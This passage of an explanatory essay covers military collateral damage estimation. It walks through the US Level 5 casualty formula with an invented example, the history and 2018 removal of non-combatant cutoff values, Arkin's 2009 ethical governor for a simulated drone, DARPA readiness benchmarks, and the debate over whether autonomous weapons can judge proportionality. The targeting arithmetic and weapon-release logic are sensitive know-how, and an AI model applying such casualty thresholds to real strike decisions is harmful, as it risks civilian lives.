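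If a school's pupils spend much of the day in the yard, dividing their number by the area of the classrooms overstates how many are indoors and misses those outside, to whom a longer radius applies. The project measured only buildings until the research that Oak Ridge presented in *What the People are Within, the Buildings Express Without* (2018), although people in some parts of the world make heavy use of yards and semi-sheltered areas.

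The most serious limit may be that the population densities do not cover a city under bombardment. *Uncertainty Quantification Techniques for Population Density Estimates*, an early description of the project, explains that they are for activities "under normal patterns of life". During a bombardment, shops close, families move in with relatives, and a school may become a shelter.

Outsiders sometimes suggest substituting a different Oak Ridge product, LandScan, which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency funds and the laboratory opened to the public in 2022 (CleanTechnica, *World Population Data — In Detail — Released To Public*, 2022). But LandScan estimates how many people are in each cell of a map grid, not the density of people in a school or a restaurant. The newer version, described in the laboratory's *LandScan mosaic enables high-resolution gridded population estimates with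 explicit uncertainty*, is more interesting as a model for Level 5. It treats a building's use, number of floors and occupancy as uncertain, runs many simulations with different values, and reports the spread of results. The researchers chose this approach because a single figure can create "a false sense of certainty" and lead to bad decisions. Level 5 still produces a single figure for each period. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge this weakness and insist that nobody present the figure as a precise "casualty count".

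### A worked example

This example uses invented densities and areas. A bomb aimed at a command post would affect a family house and a school. The house touches only the outer ring, and part of the school lies in the inner one.

| | House | School |
|---|---|---|
| Total floor area | 3,000 sq ft | 6,000 sq ft |
| Fraction affected | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Affected area | 750 sq ft | 3,000 sq ft |
| Casualty factor | 0.25 | 1.0 |
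| Density by day | 2 | 30 |
| Density by night | 4 | 0 |
| Estimate by day | 0.75 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.375 | 3 × 30 × 1.0 = 90 |
| Estimate by night | 0.75 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.75 | 3 × 0 × 1.0 = 0 |

The analyst rounds the daytime total of 90.375 up to 91 and the night total of 0.75 up to 1. If the cutoff is 5, only the daytime attack exceeds it, so the analyst records a Level 5 Low with the restriction "Night attack only". The crew must also use the weapon and fuze from the analysis.

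Now suppose displaced families are sleeping in the school, at a density of 20. The school adds 3 × 20 × 1.0 = 60 casualties at night, bringing the total to 61. The totals for both periods now exceed the cutoff, so the target is High and the decision goes to a higher authority.

If nobody knows about the families, the worksheet still shows 1. The arithmetic is correct and the table is right about a normal school at night, but the restriction sends the aircraft when the families are there. Only someone who had watched the school after dark would know to replace the zero.

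### What "Low" means at Level 5

At Levels 1 to 4, Low means that no known civilian object lies within the hazard radius, but at Level 5 it means that the casualty estimate for at least one period is at or below the cutoff. A strike with five expected casualties is therefore Low if the cutoff is five.

The label can therefore change with the cutoff even when conditions on the ground stay the same. In the example, a cutoff of zero makes the target High by night as well as by day, because 0.75 rounds up to 1. A cutoff of 100 makes it Low at any hour, even though 91 casualties are expected by day. A commander who hears only "5 Low" can't tell how many casualties are expected, which is presumably why the call has to include the casualty figures and the time restriction.

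If the day and night estimates are both too high, but intelligence shows that a festival draws people away from the neighbourhood, the analyst may record a restriction that the attack can take place only during the festival.

### Where the cutoff came from

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the air campaign against the Islamic State, told Defense Daily that the cutoff value began as a way to let commanders strike. By his account, on 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a Predator drone crew watched the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walk to his car in Kandahar. A lawyer at Central Command in Florida objected that the four people around him might be civilians. Gersten's team were sure the four were bodyguards but could not prove it, and Omar drove away.

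Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on numerical limits in advance. If the limit was six, for example, and four civilians might be beside the target, a commander could go ahead without arguing the point with a lawyer. Gersten thinks the limits gave commanders useful guidance from above, but that a number fixed beforehand cannot allow for decisions made in seconds and with poor information. This account is one participant's memory, told some twenty years later.

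The limit for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30, and the term "non-combatant cutoff value" was in use by 2011. The limit also depended on the target. Gersten recalls a value of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

It also varied by theatre. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) gave the value for Afghanistan as zero, because the Pentagon saw civilian deaths there as a liability in its relations with the Afghan government. The calculation was different in Iraq and Syria, where the Pentagon considered the Islamic State a greater threat. The law was the same in all three countries, so political considerations must explain much of the difference.

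### The campaign against the Islamic State

The campaign in Iraq and Syria began with a cutoff of zero for most targets. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a military report on a strike at Hatra, Iraq, that killed civilians even though the report listed the limit as "NCV = 0". This was only the coalition's second admission of civilian deaths in 15 months of bombing.

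Commanders later got more latitude. Military Times (2016) reported an increased tolerance for civilian casualties in April 2016, while Defense Daily dates the change to the end of that year. *US Civilian Casualties*, a Forces News report citing six anonymous Pentagon officials, describes a sliding scale based on the target's value and location. In several areas the military could accept up to 10 civilian casualties, and the riskiest missions needed White House approval.

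A cutoff's effect also depends on how readily superiors grant exceptions. When Gersten expected a strike to exceed his limit, he asked General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, for a value of perhaps 15. He says that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". If that is accurate, the limit made commanders pause and inform a superior but did not stop any strike Gersten proposed, though it may have discouraged him from proposing some.

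The Soufan Center reports that a Pentagon review of the campaign found that giving lower-ranking commanders the authority to strike was not a major factor in the rise in civilian casualties. That would weaken the case for a cutoff, which exists to move decisions to higher-ranking commanders. But the Pentagon was judging its own decision, and the centre noted that there was still confusion about how many civilian casualties the military considered acceptable.

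### Removal in 2018

The Pentagon removed the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, and few people outside the Pentagon noticed. Mike Howard, a Pentagon spokesman, told Defense Daily in 2021 that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful". The Pentagon listed the change among the lessons from the campaign that it incorporated into edition C of the instruction.

Some critics of the cutoff thought it too strict. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, argued that a value of zero goes far beyond what the law of war requires and prolongs wars, giving groups like the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Others thought the cutoff too permissive and even called it a war crime. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, replied that the war crime charge fails because of what the Rome Statute, the treaty behind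 the International Criminal Court, requires prosecutors to prove about a commander's state of mind. This defence is narrow, because a policy can be bad without being criminal, and it leaves open whether any fixed number can express proportionality.

People who regretted the removal mostly valued the cutoff because it forced a discussion. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights, said that without it nothing obliges commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable before they enter a new theatre. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, said there is strong evidence that lower cutoffs lead to better outcomes for civilians. That is plausible, but commanders may also set lower cutoffs in quieter campaigns, where fewer civilians would die anyway.

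Garlasco objected that, in his experience, the military never compared predicted deaths with actual deaths, so nobody could know whether the estimates were reliable. He argued that comparing an unreliable estimate with a cutoff achieves little, whether the cutoff is 0 or 30. This criticism applies to Level 5 as a whole, and removing the cutoff does not address it. Woods said he would have worried less about losing the cutoff if he had seen evidence that the estimates were properly calibrated.

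In 2021 the Pentagon had not yet decided whether a forthcoming instruction on civilian harm would restore the cutoff or introduce a test without numbers. Garlasco thought civilian harm mitigation, a broader practice that runs from training and planning to investigations and compensation, had already replaced the cutoff. Later editions of the methodology are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether a cutoff has returned.

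Deleting the cutoff from the methodology would not alone prevent anyone from using one. Even in 2015, the Joint Chiefs of Staff left the actual value to each operation's rules of engagement, which are usually secret, and a commander could set a limit there under another name. Howard's statement that "we stopped using them in 2018" suggests that commanders did not do so, at least up to 2021.

No public document explains what analysts have compared the estimate with since the removal, which leaves a gap at the last step of a software check. A programmer who copies that step has to choose a number that the Pentagon has said it no longer uses.

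## How does an ethical governor use a collateral damage estimate?

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype that estimates the harm from a strike, weighs it against the importance of the target using a table the group devised, and then lets a simulated drone fire or stops it. The US Army Research Office funded the work. The prototype is dated, but it is one of the few published designs that include both the harm estimate and the decision based on it.

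### Where the governor sits

Arkin's robots combine a slow planner, which works out tasks and routes, with fast reactive behaviours, which turn sensor readings almost directly into action. In the drone, the reactive behaviours propose an attack, and every lethal command must pass through the governor before it reaches the hardware. Arkin and colleagues call the governor largely a "bolt-on component". If an attack would break a rule, the governor replaces it with a non-lethal action and reports the rule to the planner and the operator.

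The rules are either prohibitions or obligations, which specify the targets that the drone must attack. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in the software between missions, while staff load the rules of engagement, including the obligations, for each mission. Every rule has a plain-language explanation for people and a logical form for the software. The rule protecting cultural sites, for example, blocks an attack when the system has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. A separate module determines whether such conditions hold, using sensor data, mission information and outside intelligence.

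The governor makes four checks in a fixed order:

1. The certainty of the identification must reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. No active prohibition may apply.
3. At least one obligation must apply, such as an order to engage enemy convoys.
4. The collateral damage estimator must find a way to attack that keeps the harm acceptable.

The third check is stricter than the law, which allows attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) defend it in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* by arguing that explicit orders help show who is responsible for a killing. Their paper describes a companion program that makes an operator read and accept each obligation before the mission and then passes the rules to the governor.

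### The search for a weapon and a release position

The estimator needs to know the target, its surroundings, the weapons on board and the target's "military necessity", which is a priority from 1 to 5. It also uses a table that gives each weapon's chance of destroying that type of target and the distances at which it causes harm. The published example is for a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius for combatants | Radius for civilians | Radius for structural damage |
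|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12, a 500-pound bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

These figures are hypothetical. In each row the civilian radius is twice the combatant radius, so the software predicts civilian casualties at distances where it would predict none among combatants. Arkin and colleagues do not explain the doubling, but it is a cautious choice.

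The search then goes as follows:

1. Select the weapon most likely to destroy the target.
2. Go through the release positions from which that weapon would succeed, and discard any that would break a prohibition, for instance by damaging a hospital.
3. For each remaining position, estimate the "carnage", which combines damage to buildings with casualties among civilians, enemy combatants and friendly troops. Keep the position with the least.
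4. Check whether that amount is acceptable for a target of this priority. If it is, approve the weapon and position.
5. If it is not, or if every position would break a prohibition, move down to a less effective weapon and search again.

Nobody outside the project can reproduce the third step, because the report gives no weights for combining the different kinds of harm. For example, it doesn't specify how many damaged houses equal one death, or whether an enemy soldier's death counts as much as a civilian's.

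The fourth step uses another hypothetical table:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

This resembles the American cutoff, which also rose with the target's importance. But that cutoff was a number of casualties, and Arkin and colleagues do not say how many casualties separate "low" from "medium" harm. At priority 5 the table allows every level of harm, so only a prohibition can stop the attack. Whoever sets the priority before take-off therefore also sets much of the limit on harm.

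The search finds the least harmful position only for the most effective weapon that passes, although the report describes it as minimising collateral damage. Suppose that, against a priority 2 target, a large bomb would cause "low" harm and a small missile none. The software approves the bomb without examining the missile.

The published outline, read literally, tests the carnage figure for the last position examined instead of the lowest figure found. This is probably a minor slip in a simplified listing, and the working program may have used the lowest figure.

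### When no option passes

The governor blocks the attack if every combination of weapon and position would either break a prohibition or do too much harm for the target's priority. In the prototype, the drone then resumed its mission, but the design also lets the planner or a human commander look for another approach.

Arkin and colleagues also considered letting people overrule the governor. One operator can immediately stop an attack the governor has approved. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must give coded authorisation to force an attack it has blocked. The operator must first read and acknowledge each rule that the attack would break, and the software then reports the override to higher authorities for review.

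The same paper suggests that it may be wise to leave out the power to force an attack, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". Without that power, the override can only err in that direction, but a governor with wrong information about the scene can still approve an attack it should have blocked.

Under the US procedure, a strike above the cutoff routinely went to a higher authority. The override covers the same situation but treats it as a possible breach of the law of war. A force that used both would need to decide whether exceeding the harm limit is a violation or a reason to ask someone more senior.

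### The two simulated missions

All the demonstrations ran in MissionLab, the laboratory's own software for planning and simulating robot missions. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) lists them as feasibility test scenarios and reports no trial on a real aircraft. The simulated drone flew a fixed route with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. It was permitted to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two "kill zones". The researchers set its controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to evaluate.

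In the first mission, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery was inside a kill zone, but it counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. The scene was based on a news report from September 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor reached the same result because its programmers had written a rule that covered the case. It did not use the harm estimate, because it starts searching for a weapon only after checking the prohibitions.

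The governor did use the collateral damage estimator in the second mission. A convoy stood between a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The obligation to engage convoys applied, and at first no prohibition did. The estimator rejected one release position for the GBU-12 because the hospital would have been inside the structural damage circle. It eventually found a position that would damage neither building, and the governor approved the strike. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the people in the taxi might die. No release position for that bomb eliminated the risk to civilians, but the target's priority allowed limited harm.

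A Hellfire missile would probably have spared the taxi, because in the hypothetical table it endangers civilians only within 20 feet (6 metres). Each missile has a 20 percent chance of destroying the convoy, and the drone had four. If the shots were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent. A commander could reasonably prefer the bomb's 90 percent chance, or accept the lower chance to protect the taxi. The software never compared the two weapons, because the bomb passed first. The choice also matters legally, because of the duty to take precautions.

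The report is also inconsistent about the convoy's priority. It first gives the value as 2, calling it relatively low, but later describes it as moderate. A value of 2 would allow "low" harm and a value of 3 "medium" harm, so readers can't tell how much of the permitted harm the taxi's occupants accounted for.

The two missions showed that the rules ran in the intended order and that the search could move a bomb away from a hospital. They did not test whether the harm estimate was accurate, because there was no independent figure to compare it with. Neither mission made the software switch to a smaller weapon or refuse an attack because the harm was too great for the priority. The identifications were correct in both missions.

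### What the researchers supplied

The estimator's answer depended on facts that it had no means of checking. In the convoy mission, they came from these sources:

| Fact | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| What the target was, and its location | The simulated drone's perception, which had already identified the convoy |
| Priority of the target | The researchers, who reasoned that the area held no known high-priority targets |
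| Where attacks were allowed | Kill zones in the mission settings |
| Protected sites | The hospital, as a landmark in the simulated area |
| Civilians | The taxi and a "heavily populated" apartment building, both part of the scene |
| Weapon effects | The hypothetical radii |
| Where the bomb would land | The position under examination, with no delivery error among the published parameters |
| Acceptable harm | The hypothetical priority table |

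Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that accurate identification is a major assumption of their research, but they believed machines would eventually achieve it. Arkin has argued that robots may one day tell lawful targets from unlawful ones better than soldiers can, and that ethical robots would then reduce civilian casualties.

The report gives less detail on how a drone would find out about the civilians. A camera might pick out a taxi, but it can't easily establish that an apartment building is heavily populated, let alone how many people are home. In the simulation, somebody had entered that fact into the scene. The problem is worse for a bomb with a 2,000-foot civilian radius, which covers more than a square kilometre. The simulated area contained a few landmarks, but a real town could have hundreds of homes inside that circle, and each would need an occupancy figure.

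### How the footprint compares with the US procedure

The governor report does not cite the military's collateral damage methodology, so any resemblance may come from their addressing the same problem. Both methods draw a circle, look for protected places inside it, try another weapon or position, and then compare the remaining harm with a limit. As long as the circle is right, the governor has an advantage because software can run these steps for far more positions than an analyst would try by hand.

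The American radius allows for errors in delivery and target location, and it changes with the fuze. The governor's radii are single numbers with no allowance for error. With a position that just clears the hospital on the simulator's map, a real bomb could therefore land close enough to damage it.

The governor's casualty estimate is also cruder than the Joint Chiefs'. Arkin and colleagues say the software estimates the number of casualties but give no formula, whereas the Joint Chiefs give one at Level 5. The published algorithm does not account for the time of day, civilians who work inside a dual-use target, or poisons that a damaged plant might release.

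How the governor treats people indoors is also unclear. The approved position was acceptable partly because the apartment building lay outside the 500-foot structural damage circle, but the civilian circle is four times as wide. If the software left out residents between the two circles, its calculation assumed that an undamaged building protects everyone inside. Level 4 is based on a similar assumption, whereas Level 5 still counts some of those residents.

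In other ways, the governor goes beyond the methodology. It has an entry for the chain gun, a type of weapon for which the Joint Chiefs of Staff require no estimate. But the entry would make little difference, because with a one-foot civilian radius and no aiming error the software would calculate almost no civilian casualties from gunfire. More importantly, the governor uses the priority table to decide whether harm is excessive, which the methodology leaves to the commander. This invites the legal and moral objection that the judgment cannot be made from a table.

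### From governors to readiness scores

Arkin told the journalist Paul Hyman that after handing in such a project "you never really know" whether the Defense Department will use it. He had received little or no feedback, although officials kept talking to him. More recent military funding has gone into the related problem of how to test whether an autonomous weapon behaves acceptably.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, runs a programme called *ASIMOV*, which aims to develop benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. DARPA lists seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales.

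*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which Arkin and his former co-author Alan Wagner wrote with two Lockheed Martin researchers, proposes such benchmarks. It scores a weapon on each of five Defense Department principles: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Each score has a number for compliance with the law of war and an optional letter for conduct that goes further. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means minimal compliance, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. The letter A is for "double intention", the principle that an attacker must actively try to reduce civilian casualties and accept some sacrifice to do so.

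Three components determine the final score. The first two, the difficulty of the task and the capability of the weapon, judged from documents such as its design and test records, are fixed before any simulation. The third is how the weapon behaves in many simulated variants of the task. The researchers connect the broad principles to this evidence by breaking each principle into smaller and smaller claims until simulation data can support them directly.

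The paper's example task is the 2009 scenario with a convoy, a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The paper presents a method still under development and reports no scores for any weapon. It does not state what its percentage improvements measure. If they measure civilian harm, testers could count the simulated people hit in each run, but a drone in the field would have to predict that number before firing.

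A second group, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), tested a simulated quadcopter that looks for military equipment such as mobile radars. Their DARPA-funded project, *REBAR*, includes Kitware researchers. They broke the same five principles into 135 measurable behaviours, then ran 215 configurations that varied the drone's direction of approach, how well things were concealed, and the density and proximity of civilians.

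The drone was good at classifying civilians, enemies and other objects, and usually completed its mission. But its pass rate on the requirement not to mark targets near bystanders was low, even in the easier configurations. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

The result is less surprising because none of the drone's reported conditions for acting concerned the distance to a civilian. The conditions were a confident detection, several observations from different angles, and consistent labels from one video frame to the next. The drone could detect the bystanders but had no governor to use that information. The 2009 prototype had a governor, but its design assumed that detection would work. REBAR records whether the drone passed or failed the bystander requirement, but does not estimate how many people an attack would harm.

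Its scores can also mislead a buyer who ignores the confidence figures reported with them. Each behaviour has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and the drone's score for a group of behaviours is the lowest difficulty among those it passed. In one of the paper's examples, a drone passes tests of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 and scores 30, with 100 percent confidence. On the next run it fails the easiest test, so its score rises to 50 while the confidence falls to about 66 percent. Diller and colleagues report both numbers so that successes and failures stay visible.

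### Newer decision software

Other recent work deals with the decision to fire and takes the harm estimate as given. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) examines how software should weigh "force protection", a stand-in for the military advantage of an attack, against "proportionality". A higher proportionality score means that the weapon is more likely to have permission to fire. The paper assumes that a trusted system supplies reliable scores for both.

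Their results depend heavily on the weights. In the worked example, one scenario averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the other averages 8 and 10. With weights of 0.54 and 0.46, based on how much the scores vary in simulation, the first scenario ranks first, with 9.94 to 8.92. Another method compares that variation with an expert's prior beliefs and gives proportionality a weight of 0.93. The second scenario then scores higher, with 9.86 to 4.77. The scenarios' average scores are the same in both calculations, so a perfect casualty estimate would not have settled the ranking.

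Basing weights on variation has another drawback. Akay and colleagues point out that if casualties are high in every simulated scenario, they vary little and so should receive less weight. This makes sense for choosing between options that are equally bad for civilians. But Akay and colleagues also suggest that an autonomous weapon could use the method to decide whether to fire at all. In that decision, high casualties under every option are a strong reason to hold fire.

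*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes newer governors that combine learned risk assessment with explicit rules about obligations. It also proposes tracking how far a system's behaviour drifts from acceptable conduct over time, whereas earlier governors judged single actions or short plans. Neither approach is a method for estimating the casualties of a strike.

Tests of language models can skip the estimate in the same way. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of military law and doctrine, one multiple-choice question describes a target whose destruction would probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" military advantage. The right answer is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. The model has to recognise the legal rule, but it does not have to estimate the casualties or decide whether 15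 is excessive.

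## Can a casualty estimate settle whether an attack is proportionate?

A casualty estimate alone cannot settle whether an attack is proportionate, because it covers the expected harm but not the military advantage. Most writers on both sides of the debate about autonomous weapons accept this. They disagree about whether a person can weigh the advantage and set a limit on harm before launch, so that the software only has to compare the estimate with that limit.

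The weapons in question can select and engage targets without further human input once someone activates them. Wood (2025), in the Texas National Security Review, calls this the predominant definition.

### The three parts of the test

In *AWS Compliance with the Ethical Principle of Proportionality*, the philosopher Zając (2023) divides the proportionality test into three parts: estimating the collateral damage, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the damage would be excessive relative to the advantage. He argues that different people can do these jobs, as commanders already do when they rely on analysts for the estimate. Otherwise, he points out, lawyers and philosophers could not judge any case, since few of them can work out what a bomb does to a building.

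Software could therefore take over the estimating. Zając describes that job as "physics, not ethics." It involves predicting, for example, whether a 2,000-pound bomb aimed at a bridge will bring down an inhabited building nearby. Zając's description fits the first four levels better than the fifth, where the result also depends on how many people are at home.

Somebody also has to decide which deaths to count. Suppose the strike on the bridge damages a power plant and cuts off a city's electricity for days. Some people then die of treatable conditions because their phones are dead and they can't call an ambulance. Zając thinks an attacker must count such deaths, though he expects some lawyers to disagree about what the law requires. He would have staff load the locations of essential infrastructure into the weapon, with restrictions on attacking anything near them. The Level 5 formula has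 no term for such deaths, so a governor that relied on it would not count them.

Military advantage is harder to express as a number than expected casualties. Commanders can often estimate how many people an attack will kill, but seldom how many it will save. According to the Red Cross commentary on the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Zając quotes, the advantage can only consist of ground gained and enemy forces destroyed or weakened. The value of either depends on the plan. A tank matters much more, for example, if it blocks the road a commander has chosen for an offensive.

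Even when the expected civilian harm and military advantage are both known, people disagree about how to compare them. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that a nation must weigh its soldiers' lives roughly equally with those of enemy civilians. He thinks it is wrong to kill significantly more civilians than the soldiers saved, but not necessarily wrong to kill 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers. Zając applies this to a real case in which an American captain, under fire with two wounded men, fired missiles at a building that he knew held a mother and child. Hurka's rule would allow this if the wounded men would otherwise have died, but not if the building had held two mothers and four children.

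Most cases are less clear than that, because they also involve injuries, homes, hospitals or cathedrals. Zając thinks reasonable answers can differ by a factor of ten or more, and that anyone who claimed to know that saving one life justifies making seven families homeless but not eight would seem insane. Sorting harm and advantage into categories does not remove the difficulty. One scheme he discusses rates each as marginal, moderate or substantial, but people would still argue about what "moderate" means. He makes the same objection to Arkin's table of priorities and permitted harm.

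### What Schmitt and Thurnher claim

*Out of the Loop* (2013), by the law-of-war scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, defends autonomous weapons against calls for a ban. They write that there is "no question" that programmers could make such weapons perform "CDEM-like analyses" (CDEM is the collateral damage estimation methodology), because the analysis uses "objective data and scientific algorithms". That description overstates how objective the population tables are.

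The claim concerns only the likelihood of harm to civilians near the target. In the next paragraph, Schmitt and Thurnher write that the analysis "would not resolve" whether an attack complies with the rule of proportionality. They see the methodology as a policy tool for determining how senior the approving officer must be, and that officer must still weigh the harm against the military advantage. Citing them for the view that a machine would obey the law just by running the methodology misreads them.

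### The case against delegation

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, one of the best-known critics of autonomous weapons, raised two especially serious ethical concerns in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009). He argued that these weapons cannot tell combatants from non-combatants and that they cannot ensure that the military advantage outweighs the civilian casualties.

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey explains that a computer can carry out any procedure somebody can write down in enough detail, but he thinks no definition of "civilian" exists that a programmer could turn into code. The argument seems to apply at least as strongly to "excessive", which the law of war leaves undefined.

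Sharkey also separates an "easy" proportionality problem from a "hard" one. The easy problem is to choose and aim the weapon that will do the least harm, and he accepts that a robot might do this well. The hard problem is to decide whether to use lethal force at all in a given situation. Most of the US procedure's steps, and most of the searching in Arkin's prototype, address the easy problem.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that fully autonomous weapons could not meet the standards of the law of war, including proportionality. In a passage that Schmitt and Thurnher quote, the organisation says that the proportionality test "requires more than a balancing of quantitative data" and that nobody could program a robot to duplicate the psychological processes behind human judgment. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the law requires reasonableness, not perfection, and that people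 in combat also face events they do not understand. Their reply is fair but incomplete, because a confused pilot has still made a judgment about the attack, and Human Rights Watch objects that the machine would make none.

Zając agrees with the critics on this point. In 2023 he held that judging excessiveness takes a detailed understanding of a society and its values, which no software below human-level intelligence has. This may not be true of later systems. The lack of a common unit is a different kind of obstacle because it affects people too. They deal with it by making a judgment that other reasonable commanders could recognise as defensible, and by taking responsibility for it.

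Human judgment is not a very high standard for the machine to meet, however. Zając cites research suggesting that commanders tend to overrate the advantage of the moves they prefer and to value their own troops' lives above those of civilians. He quotes the lawyer Judith Gardam, who wrote that the proportionality rule's lack of precision works in favour of the military. A fixed limit would at least stop an officer from stretching the rule during an attack, though whoever set the limit could already have stretched it.

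### Deciding before launch

The usual reply to the critics is that a commander can make the judgment and the machine can carry it out. In a post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, the American lawyer Rebecca Crootof accepts that nobody can delegate the proportionality analysis to autonomous weapons at present. She argues that using them can still be lawful, because the law requires only that an attacker use a weapon lawfully given what is known at the time of deployment. Another contributor to the same exchange agrees that nobody has found a way to quantify the final weighing, but sees no absolute need for the weapon to do it.

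Zając puts the question in a similar way. Instead of asking whether machines can judge proportionality, he asks whether people can sometimes judge it for them in advance. He offers three ways to do so:

- **Avoid civilians.** The weapon operates only where an attack would do no more than negligible harm to them, such as at sea, in the air or in empty desert. A robot can also take risks that a soldier could not be asked to take, such as waiting until the enemy has fired.
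- **Set a limit for one target.** A commander assesses a particular target, decides how much harm destroying it would justify, and sends the weapon. The software estimates the harm at the time of attack and fires only if the estimate is within the limit.
- **Set a "price tag" for a class of targets.** Every few days, commanders decide how many civilian lives it is worth to destroy, say, a tank in a given sector. The weapon then looks for tanks there.

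Setting a limit for one target changes current practice the least. A pilot on a planned strike already follows conditions set by a superior, and Zając sees no moral difference in replacing the pilot with another tool. Lucas (2013), in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, similarly argues that a lawful and justified mission does not become wrong merely because reliable software has replaced the pilot. Lucas, a philosopher who taught at the US Naval Academy, thinks that weapons need to be safe, reliable and programmed to follow the law, but do not need to be ethical. He would require them to do at least as well as people performing similar tasks in similar circumstances.

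His principle covers a mission that somebody has already judged, but it less clearly covers a weapon looking for any tank it can find, because nobody has considered the particular attack the weapon will make.

Schmitt and Thurnher also discuss setting a limit for a class of targets. A weapon might be allowed to cause at most X civilian casualties when attacking a tank, if a person had already determined that X generally complies with the proportionality rule. Because a tank's value depends on the situation, they require X to be either very conservative or adjustable. They suggest that one civilian for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in high-intensity fighting, and that a commander who disagreed at some stage of a war would not use a weapon with that setting. An adjustable limit could be changed before launch or by radio. Later, software might raise the limit when it found tanks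 massed together, or change it depending on whether a tank was heading towards or away from the front.

### Objections to the price tag

Zając answers several critics of this last idea. The lawyer Marcus Wagner wrote that nobody can determine in advance the value of destroying a radar installation at a particular moment. Zając agrees if "in advance" means outside the context of any particular war or battle, but he thinks commanders can often judge that value a few hours ahead. Otherwise, he argues, nobody could lawfully fire artillery or torpedoes, which also take time to arrive.

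Louise Doswald-Beck, another lawyer, objected that it is impossible to say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając replies that rough limits are still possible. He expects reasonable people to agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is nearly always excessive, and that killing one usually is not. This settles the extreme cases but leaves a very wide range between them. A programmer needs a single number, and the only safe choice is one near the bottom of that range.

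Daniele Amoroso criticizes the method as a "price tag" that he thinks would reduce a moral judgment to arithmetic and ignore differences between civilians, such as whether they are children. Zając rejects the idea that some civilians' lives count for more than others, because it could lead attackers to treat the rest as acceptable targets. He also compares the price tag to formulas for emergency triage and for distributing COVID vaccines, which experts wrote in advance so that outcomes would not depend on a local doctor's intuition.

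The medical comparison is weaker than he suggests. A vaccine formula distributes a benefit among people who all have a claim to it, whereas a casualty limit sets how many civilians an army may kill for its own purposes, and those civilians had no part in setting it.

### When the target's value changes

A fixed casualty limit works only while the judgment behind it still holds. In a hypothetical case, a commander sends an autonomous weapon at 6 a.m. to destroy a tank that covers a bridge. Her troops must cross at 10, so she accepts up to four civilian casualties. At 8 they find another crossing, but the weapon is out of radio contact. At 9 it reaches the tank, estimates three casualties and fires because the estimate is within her limit.

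The estimate may be accurate, and the limit was reasonable when she set it. But by 9 the tank was worth no more than any other, for which she might have accepted only one casualty. Nobody judged that what the attack would now achieve justified three deaths.

Zając notes that a pilot or submarine crew out of contact may, like a robot, act on outdated orders, and he considers the robot's strike no more criminal than theirs. He would also give each judgment an "expiry date" that depends on the target. An important railway will probably matter just as much tomorrow, while a building at the centre of the enemy's defence may lose its importance within an hour.

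An expiry date reduces the risk but does not remove it, since the troops might have found their new crossing at 6.30. The comparison with a pilot is also imperfect. Attackers must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, and a pilot may see something that makes this clear, such as the tank's crew walking away from it. Software that compares an estimate with a stored limit can respond to a crowd near the tank, but it cannot detect that the tank no longer matters militarily.

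The price tag handles this case better. Zając bases it only on how much destroying any tank helps wear down the enemy, and assumes that a tank's position adds no value. The limit would therefore have been about one from the start, and the weapon would have held fire at three. It would also have held fire if the crossing had gone ahead as planned, leaving the troops to face the tank. The method is safe here because it rules out attacks that a commander on the spot could justify.

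It still fails when even the general value disappears, for instance because the crew has abandoned the tank or the enemy is about to surrender. Zając concedes that the weapon might not recognise an abandoned vehicle. He thinks commanders should allow for such errors, and adds that destroying the vehicle at least stops the enemy from recovering it.

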